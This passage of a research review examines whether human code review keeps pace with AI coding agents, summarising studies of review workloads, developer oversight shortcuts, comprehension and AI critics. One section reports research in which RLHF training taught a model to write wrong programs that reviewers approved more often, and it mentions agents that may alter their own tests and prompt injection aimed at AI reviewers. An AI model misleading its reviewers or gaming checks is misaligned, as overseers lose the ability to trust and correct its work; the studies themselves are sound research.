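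The share of employees who review code rose by 14%, so each reviewer had only about 8% more pull requests to handle. In the simple queueing model, that increase would lengthen the wait by 49% if reviewers had previously been busy about 81% of the time. The model probably oversimplifies, because each pull request also needed more comments and corrections.

The result for completed tasks doesn't rule out an effect from agents. A small increase could fail to reach statistical significance, and new ways of working may take time to increase output. Companies also chose when to adopt agents, so if many did so just as they started harder projects, reviews might have slowed down even without agents.

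### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers treat its results as an upper bound.

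The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth would have happened without AI, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Only about 12% came immediately, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more.

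The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average increase after adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lower ones are not clearly distinguishable from zero. Developers also chose how much to use AI, and productive developers may simply use it more.

The effect on review is easier to see:

| Share of pull requests that received | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
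| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Over the same period, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times. Based on these figures and the table, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many went through without any human review.

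The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers gave the extra code little attention, but it doesn't prove that they became careless, because a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without commenting.

At the average company in Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers commented more on each pull request and the wait grew. At this company, AI reviewers took over much of the work, but pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size.

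### Why a stable revert rate is ambiguous

Programmers can revert a merged change that causes trouble, which restores the earlier code. At this company, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and the share that reviewers allowed to merge stayed about the same. This could mean that the AI reviewers and the remaining human review were good enough, or that more faults went unnoticed.

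A fault leads to a revert only if it gets past review, somebody notices it, and that person decides to undo the change instead of correcting it. If 2% of merged changes are faulty and people notice and revert half of them, the revert rate is 1%. If 4% are faulty but people notice and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of merged changes with a fault that stays in place rises from 1% to 3%.

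People who review less code might well know it less well and so notice less. They might also prefer to ask an agent for a quick correction, which appears in the records as a bug fix. He and colleagues found that bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no records of the bugs themselves, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones introduced by AI.

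The researchers did check for repairs soon after a merge, and found that in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but the test can't link a fix to the change that made it necessary, and it misses problems that take longer to appear. The merge rate is even weaker evidence about quality, because it also rises when reviewers are more lenient.

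A company could learn more by having experienced engineers thoroughly examine a random sample of merged changes. If the company had also chosen at random which changes received an earlier human review, comparing the faults found in reviewed and unreviewed changes would show what that review adds. The engineers would still miss some faults, so how accurately people judge AI-written code would also matter.

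### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code written with AI reaches users. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal usage data for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared the two afterward. Using the earlier year avoids a control group in which many people use AI privately, but other changes between the two years can be mistaken for effects of AI. To try to limit this risk, the researchers ran the same test on coding tools without AI.

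The table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people, whose work at the later stages has not sped up as much. They model each stage as a combination of the output X from the stage before and human effort H, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. A low value means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of this model that gives both inputs equal weight, output is

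Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and H both start at 1, doubling X raises Y by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by only 26% unless people also did more work.

The elasticity comes from fitting the model to the falling multiples, so it can't show by itself that review limits releases. Much of the decline occurs between lines of code and commits, before review could be involved. Agents may write longer code for the same job, or developers may discard a lot of it. Review can affect the later fall, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, but so can everything else that happens before a release.

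More releases also don't necessarily mean more use. Across four large marketplaces for apps and other software, the number of new apps generally rose, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. Either many of the new apps were poor or people had trouble finding them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which would include many workflows.

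### Is review really the bottleneck?

Some engineers think the emphasis on code review is mistaken. An article from the publisher O'Reilly argues that product decisions, design, quality testing, legal compliance and release procedures have always limited delivery, so faster coding only adds to the unfinished work waiting at those stages.

The article cites vendor data from CircleCI, a company that sells automated software building and testing. Across 28 million automated runs, activity rose in the separate copies of code where developers try out changes, while the flow of changes into main versions stayed flat or fell. The data fit either explanation, because a change usually has to pass both review and automated tests before it reaches the main version.

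Other vendor data are similarly mixed. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, surveyed 1,528 professionals, and 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. But IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that GitLab also names compliance, security scanning, deployment and incident response as places where work waits. "Validating" could include several of these. Commenting on an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's paper, Jellyfish suggested that output might also stay flat because engineers spend the time they save on tests and old problems, or because companies keep AI away from their most important features.

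How teams group their releases also matters. A team that publishes a new version once a month will make twelve releases a year whether each one contains 20 changes or 40, so a count of releases wouldn't show a doubling of output. This could explain part of the gap that Demirer and colleagues found, but it is a weaker explanation for Chen and Stratton's result, because a team can usually mark a task as complete without waiting for a monthly release. A shortage of product decisions would explain that result better, because faster programmers can't complete more features for long if managers ask for the same number as before.

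Review clearly takes more time than it used to, since reviewers request more corrections and leave more comments. It is less certain that review limits how much teams deliver, because the time from submission to merging also includes waiting for automated tests and for the author to reply. Companies could record these waits separately, or give randomly chosen teams more review time and see whether they deliver more.

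Several of these limits seem to apply at once at Anthropic. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more. She named verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks, and also mentioned the systems that build and test the code.

OpenAI's estimates measure how often agents finish its research tasks without help, but not how much checking the successful tasks need afterwards. The company is also assessing its own product on its own work.

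### Do people check agents' work less?

Findings differ on how people treat changes written by agents. LinearB, another vendor of tools for engineering teams, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. Pull requests from agents waited more than five times as long for a review as others, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. Even in the best-performing organisations, people merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of those from humans. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to be accepted as others.

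*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' pull requests on public GitHub projects get merged several times faster than human ones. One reason may be that the person who started the agent often approves its work. Nobody else reviewed 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones. Agents' work appears to get more independent review than human work if the person who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and less if that person counts as the author.

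In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents on GitHub had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests from humans. Public projects seem to have become more careful, while He and colleagues' company handed more of its review to AI. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the difference is unlikely to come from rival teams with opposing views.

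### What programmers say has changed

Because the records were hard to interpret, Agarwal and colleagues turned to what programmers write about review. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit discussions and had a language model label a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026. They used the labels to build a theory of how AI changes review, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

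Problems with review most often start with the volume of code. Reviewers with more to read skim it, or get tired and approve changes without much thought. Many programmers also find AI-written code harder to judge because it looks polished. An experienced reviewer might once have taken clumsy code as a warning, but AI can write tidy code that contains a serious mistake. There may also be nobody to ask why the code works as it does, so the reviewer has to work out its purpose.

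Some programmers say they now check the overall design and leave the details to automated reviewers instead of reading each line. This saves time, but they may not understand the program well enough to repair it. Programmers who write less code and review it less closely may also lose the skill they need to review it well.

Programmers disagree most about automated review. Some report that it catches real faults across many files, while others find that it comments on style, raises false alarms and misses serious problems. They also disagree about whether formal review rules slow work down. Requiring human review for every change adds delay, but requiring it only for risky changes can reduce that delay.

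The study draws on 3,100 documents rather than a survey. People with strong views write more, some articles advertise a product, and AI may have written some of the material. The study helps explain how review might fail, but it can't show how often it does. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as a set of claims for others to test.

### From code changes to workflows

When a company stores its workflows as code and programmers review them, data about code changes are a reasonable guide to reviewers' workload. Twice as many generated workflows would probably lengthen the review queue much as twice as many agent-written pull requests would. Reviewers would also be similarly tempted to approve a polished script without comment.

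The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A pull request that alters one sentence in the instructions for `screen` could change the verdict on every study in every later iron review. A reviewer couldn't judge the new sentence just by reading it and would have to run the workflow on test questions. Counts of comments and approvals don't show whether anyone ran those tests.

Reverting is also less helpful. If a faulty workflow has sent the wrong advice to 300 patients, restoring the old version protects future patients but doesn't correct the advice already sent. Pull request data don't include the number of times a workflow ran between the mistake and its discovery, which a clinic would need to measure this damage.

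Many workflows also never become pull requests. A small business may build one on a platform such as Dify, and Claude Code can write a script, run it once and discard it. The person approving such a workflow may be a nurse or an accountant who has never reviewed code, and the GitHub and company data include nobody in quite that position.

In the systems that Pan and colleagues studied, people also check individual results while the system is running. If a person has to intervene at least every ten steps, a 50-step job stops for her at least four times, and a thousand such jobs stop at least 4,000 times. Approving the workflow's code once doesn't reduce the number of stops unless she also trusts it to run further on its own. A useful record of workflow review would therefore include how many workflows people approve, how closely they read them, how many runs they check afterwards, and what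 faults they find.

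## Studies of how well people judge AI-written programs, alone and with help

A judge who approves every workflow without reading it works quickly, and if 5% of the workflows are faulty, she is right 95% of the time. Her speed and overall accuracy therefore don't show whether she is checking anything. Her false positive rate, the share of faulty workflows she approves, does show this, because it is 100%. A full account also includes the share of sound workflows she rejects, since a judge who rejected everything would have a false positive rate of zero.

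Company records can show that reviews take longer, but rarely which approved changes were faulty. To measure a reviewer's accuracy, researchers have to use programs whose faults they already know, and few studies have done this.

### What developers inspect

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 16 used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers.

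Much of the developers' oversight happened before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, agreed on a plan with it and divided the job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work. Afterwards they looked through the changed files, ran tests or had the agent explain what it had done. They checked more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code for a large shared system, while another let the agent work freely on a demonstration.

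Most of them also took shortcuts when they reviewed the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four:

| Shortcut | What the developer assumes | How it could fail in the iron review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking the plan instead of the work | The agent followed the plan | The plan is right, but the code passes `screen` the old question |
| Treating passed tests as proof | The tests cover everything that matters | No test question ever needs `widen` |
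| Skimming summaries, function names and changed files | A serious problem would stand out | The faulty line looks almost the same as the correct one |
| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area | The agent knows more than the developer | The judge can't assess the risk of bias in a trial |

One developer read only the plan and the result, and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between". Another had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. A third gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but less than it seems, because AI judges in Hossain and colleagues' experiment made many of the same mistakes.

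Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The developers had good reasons for them. For example, when they asked an agent to fix one problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. But developers who take necessary shortcuts can still miss faults, and interviews can't show how many. The developers were also experienced, worked mostly for one well-funded company and gave their agents fairly small tasks. A workflow that runs for hours would be harder to review with any of these shortcuts.

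### Understanding code that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code after an agent has written it for them. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves. Both systems used GPT-4.1.

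The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from the snippets in the questions. Some questions tested recall, such as which functions the program contained. Others asked what a snippet was for, or how the page would behave if a snippet changed. Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their program, with only the chatbot to help them.

Agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. When they had to extend their code without the agent, they did not do significantly better than the others. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users started with better code but understood it less, and that these two effects roughly cancelled out.

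The way agent users reviewed edits was also related to their understanding. Many used several methods, so the groups overlap:

| How users handled the agent's edits | Users | Score on questions about their code | Score on a test of prior knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Rejected the edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
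| Accepted all the edits at once | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted the edits file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

The seven who went file by file also knew more to begin with. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for this, but the groups were small. Even the careful reviewers scored below the average for students who had written their own code.

This doesn't prove that agent users would be worse at judging a program. The experiment never asked them to find a fault, and a judge normally has the code in front of her. The agent group did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not on predicting what would happen if the code changed, which is probably the closest of the four to reviewing an edit.

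The students noticed that they understood less, but most still preferred the agent. If this holds for other users, people are unlikely to choose slower tools to preserve their understanding, especially when nobody tests it.

### Programs that looked right to reviewers

Training can also make a model's programs harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If raters approve some wrong answers, the model may learn to produce more like them.

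The programming experiment used simple tests as a stand-in for human ratings. In a pilot study, the researchers had noticed that reviewers usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

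Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers checked whether each program was correct by running the full set of tests for its problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

Training raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely increased the share of programs that were correct. The false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that students approved, rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If half of all programs were wrong and reviewers approved 80% of the correct ones, that rise would increase the share of approved programs that are wrong from 27% to 37%.

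The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But these programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely more on tests, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the full set instead, its wrong programs misled people far less often, so the weak reward seems to have caused much of the problem.

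The paper also reports large effects on questions about long passages, but these results are now doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and found serious bugs. The training software cut the passages so short that most no longer contained the answer, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. When the critics corrected and reran one of the two question-answering experiments, the model's answers became more accurate and the misleading effect disappeared.

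Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, which matters more for workflows. Its result has not been repeated and comes from one small model and ten reviewers. They also do not dispute the general claim that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The incomplete checkers discussed earlier give workflow generators a similar incentive.

### Critiques that find bugs and invent them

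*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 meant to help reviewers by writing comments on a program's faults. To create examples with known errors, OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The researchers then trained the model on people's ratings of its critiques.

CriticGPT found more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. On programs with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and they reported fewer that didn't exist.

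False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 workflows are faulty, and an AI critic flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 4 faulty workflows and 9 or 10 sound ones, so about 70% of its alarms will be false. Investigating the 14 or so flagged workflows still takes much less time than reviewing all 100, but a judge who has dismissed several false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

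Later systems show the same trade-off. OpenAI designed the code reviewer in its Codex coding system to comment less often, even though it would then miss some faults. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own programmers changed their code after just over half of the comments. A change shows that the programmer took the comment seriously, but the bug may have been trivial, and the figure doesn't include faults that the reviewer missed. In an independent 2025 test, SWR-Bench, automated reviewers performed poorly overall on 1,000 pull requests, although they were better at spotting code that behaved wrongly than at spotting other problems.

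### Finding the step that failed

Ought, whose case for supervising steps and not just results came up in the discussion of theory, also tested a way of doing it. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), its researchers improved programs made of several model calls, much like the iron review, by repeating four steps:

1. Run the program on questions with known answers and choose a run that went wrong.
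2. Open the trace to see what went into each model call and what came out.
3. Follow the error back to the first call that produced a bad output from good inputs.
4. Improve that call by dividing it into smaller ones, giving it more context or telling the model to reason step by step. Then run the program again.

They built a tool called ICE to display the traces, and applied the method to three tasks:

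| Task | Accuracy of a simpler program | Accuracy after refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judging how well a trial's participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, but they come from several kinds of improvement and a lot of expert attention. The experiment can't show how large the gains would have been if the same hours had gone into the instructions for a single call. The models were also much weaker than current ones, which might do these tasks well without dividing them up.

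A trace can show a judge a fault that is hard to see in the code. The faulty line in the iron review's stale-question bug looks reasonable, but in a trace of a run that used `widen`, the second round of `screen` calls would contain the old question. To catch the bug, the judge would have to open a run in which the first search had failed and look at the inputs as well as the outputs.

Ought's researchers knew what every step was for because they had designed the programs. When a model breaks the task into steps, the judge first has to work out what each step is for, and some may have no clear purpose. She also needs known answers to recognise a bad run. The method should still be practical for a workflow that many people will use. If she spends three hours refining the workflow and it then runs 1,000 times, her work comes to about 11 seconds per run. For a script that Claude Code writes,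 runs once and discards, the three hours would probably exceed the time the script saved.

Models could do the searching for her, but so far they have been poor at it. The 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced a collection of failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. On TRAIL, a 2025 test with 148 long, human-labelled traces, the best model scored 11% for finding errors and naming their type. Newer models do better, but the frontier models that Rahman and colleagues tested still missed the first mistake in most runs.

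These scores may understate how useful the models are to a person. Exact-match scoring counts a near miss as a failure, but a model that is usually close to the faulty step could still narrow the search. A judge would also get more help from a list of five suspicious steps that includes the real fault than from one confident guess. But a judge who trusts a model that is usually wrong could end up repairing steps that already worked.

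AFlow and GEPA already automate a similar cycle, but they select programs for higher scores, not for whether a person can understand them. Automating Ought's method this way would keep the gains in accuracy, but the judge might not still be able to inspect the result.

### What tests, proofs and AI reviewers can confirm

**Tests** confirm that a program behaves correctly in the cases somebody thought of. They are quick to run and easy to explain, and a judge who can't read code can often still say what the right output should be. They are less valuable when the same system writes both the code and the tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that such tests are not independent evidence, and that the judge has to check whether they match what she wanted. Ferris and Bonilla cite research showing that models write less accurate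 tests, and catch fewer bugs with them, when the prompt contains incorrect code. Writing the tests from the request alone, before any code exists, would be safer.

**Proofs** cover every input but only confirm what the specification states. A person could specify that the iron review's summary cites only studies that `screen` accepted, and the program with the stale-question bug would satisfy this. To rule out the bug, somebody would have to think to specify that `screen` always receives the latest question. No specification can settle whether a trial's risk of bias is "tolerably low" until people define the phrase precisely.

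Models can also write specifications, but these need checking too. On VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in the proof language Lean, the best general-purpose model wrote a correct specification about half the time and completed a proof less than 5% of the time. Models have since become much better at formal proofs. This makes accuracy in writing specifications more important, because a valid proof of the wrong specification could easily convince a judge who sees only that the proof succeeded.

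**AI reviewers** can look for problems that nobody has listed and comment on things that are hard to formalise, such as a confusing instruction. They are also the least certain of the three aids. In the port of Bun, they caught some subtle bugs but missed one that was easier to see. Claude models both built and routinely reviewed the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, so the reviewers may have tended to miss the same problems as the builders. For difficult decisions, the operator consulted models from several companies, which answered without seeing each other's responses. This probably helps somewhat, although models from different companies also share errors.

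Tests, proofs and AI reviewers work best together because they fail in different ways. A test could run the iron review on a question whose first search finds nothing, a proof could show that the loop always ends, and an AI reviewer could point out that the instructions for `screen` are ambiguous. The judge still has to decide whether these checks cover what she cares about.

Ferris and Bonilla recall that after the first FORTRAN compiler appeared in 1957, programmers gradually stopped checking the machine code it produced. They relied instead on standard test suites, on random programs run through several compilers and, much later, on compilers mathematically proven correct. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because a compiler translates a precise program by fixed rules, whereas a coding agent has to guess what a vague request means and may be able to change its own tests.

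### Should people still inspect the code?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that mandatory human review should end for most changes. He points out that review was never very good at finding deep bugs. A 2015 study at Microsoft concluded that most of its value came from spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Review also takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours at large companies. When an agent writes hundreds of lines, he expects people to approve them because they look right and the tests pass, which gives a false sense of security. He proposes that independent agents review routine changes and that people review risky changes, new designs and regulated code.

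He also answers objections. One AI reviewer might miss a fault, so he suggests that several review the change and approve it only if they agree. A specialised security model could check for vulnerabilities in case the author and reviewer share blind spots. He concedes that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the reviewer inside the code.

Wang and colleagues agree that reading long lists of changes works badly, but conclude that agents should show people something better. An agent that builds a web page could present the page, and one that processes data could summarise how it treated missing values. They also propose measuring how easy an agent's work is to check. Their measure, V = E[A(s, y)], is the average, over many outputs, of the agreement A between a person's verdict s and the correct verdict y. The choice of A matters because, under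 simple accuracy, a judge who approves everything would score 0.95 on workflows of which 5% are faulty.

Neither paper tests its proposal. Monperrus presents no new data, and the evidence he cites falls short of his conclusion. Success on SWE-bench shows that agents can write patches but doesn't show that they can recognise bad ones, and the benchmark itself has serious flaws. The main studies he cites on AI review date from 2022 and 2023, and show that some of its comments are about as good as a trained person's. His case also needs evidence of how many faults reach users when AI is the only reviewer, which these studies don't provide.

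Wang and colleagues draw on surveys in which many programmers distrust AI code, and show that agents' patches are consistently longer than human ones. They report no experiment in which people catch more faults with a preview or a summary than with the code. Balepur and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that such displays help, since their agent group had summaries and highlighted changes and still understood less. Those displays were fairly ordinary, though, and one designed around a particular kind of fault might do better. A summary can also mislead, because an agent that misunderstood the request may repeat the misunderstanding when it describes its work.

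The two positions differ less in practice than their titles suggest. Under both, people would spend less time on individual lines of code, and Monperrus would keep people in charge of the riskiest changes. The disagreement is over whether a person should look at routine changes at all.

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes rules for how much human review each coding task should get at regulated companies. The rules sort tasks by their legal importance, how directly they affect customers, whether they can be undone and how sensitive the data are. People approve the most serious tasks before any code is written and again before release. They approve the next group only before release, and the rest go through automatically with monitoring. Kang, who works for a consultancy, estimates from a model rather than a trial that companies would keep 84 to 97% of the speed that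 agents provide. He acknowledges that a task with confident but wrong information about its risk could be missorted and go through without the review it needs.

Sorting by consequences also suits workflows, because a small change can have large effects. Some human inspection seems worth keeping until someone has measured what AI reviewers miss when they work alone.

### Judges and whole workflows

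No published experiment appears to have given people complete AI-written workflows with known faults and measured how many they caught. Wen and colleagues' reviewers judged short programs. Balepur and colleagues' students answered questions about a small website, and the maintainers in METR's study judged patches whose faults nobody had identified beforehand. Ought's researchers inspected whole multi-step programs, but they were designers trying to improve them. The healthcare operator judged a whole system for months, but she was only one person, and nobody knew how many faults the system had.

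The difference matters because a workflow can fail in ways that a short program can't. Two correct steps can be wrongly connected, a failed subagent can be missing from the results, or a tool can change its units after the judge approves the workflow. The judge may also see much less than the reviewers in these experiments did, perhaps only the list of phases in an approval prompt.

An experiment could begin with 40 workflows, half of which each contain one planted fault of these kinds. Judges who know the subject but not necessarily programming would be randomly assigned to see the list of phases, the script, the script with traces of several runs, or all of these with an AI reviewer's comments. Each judge would have a fixed total time to divide among the workflows as they chose. The researchers would count the faulty workflows the judges approved, the sound ones they rejected and the ones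 they never reached. Repeating the experiment with 80 workflows in the same time would show whether the judges fell behind, as expected from a simple queue, or kept up by approving more faulty workflows.
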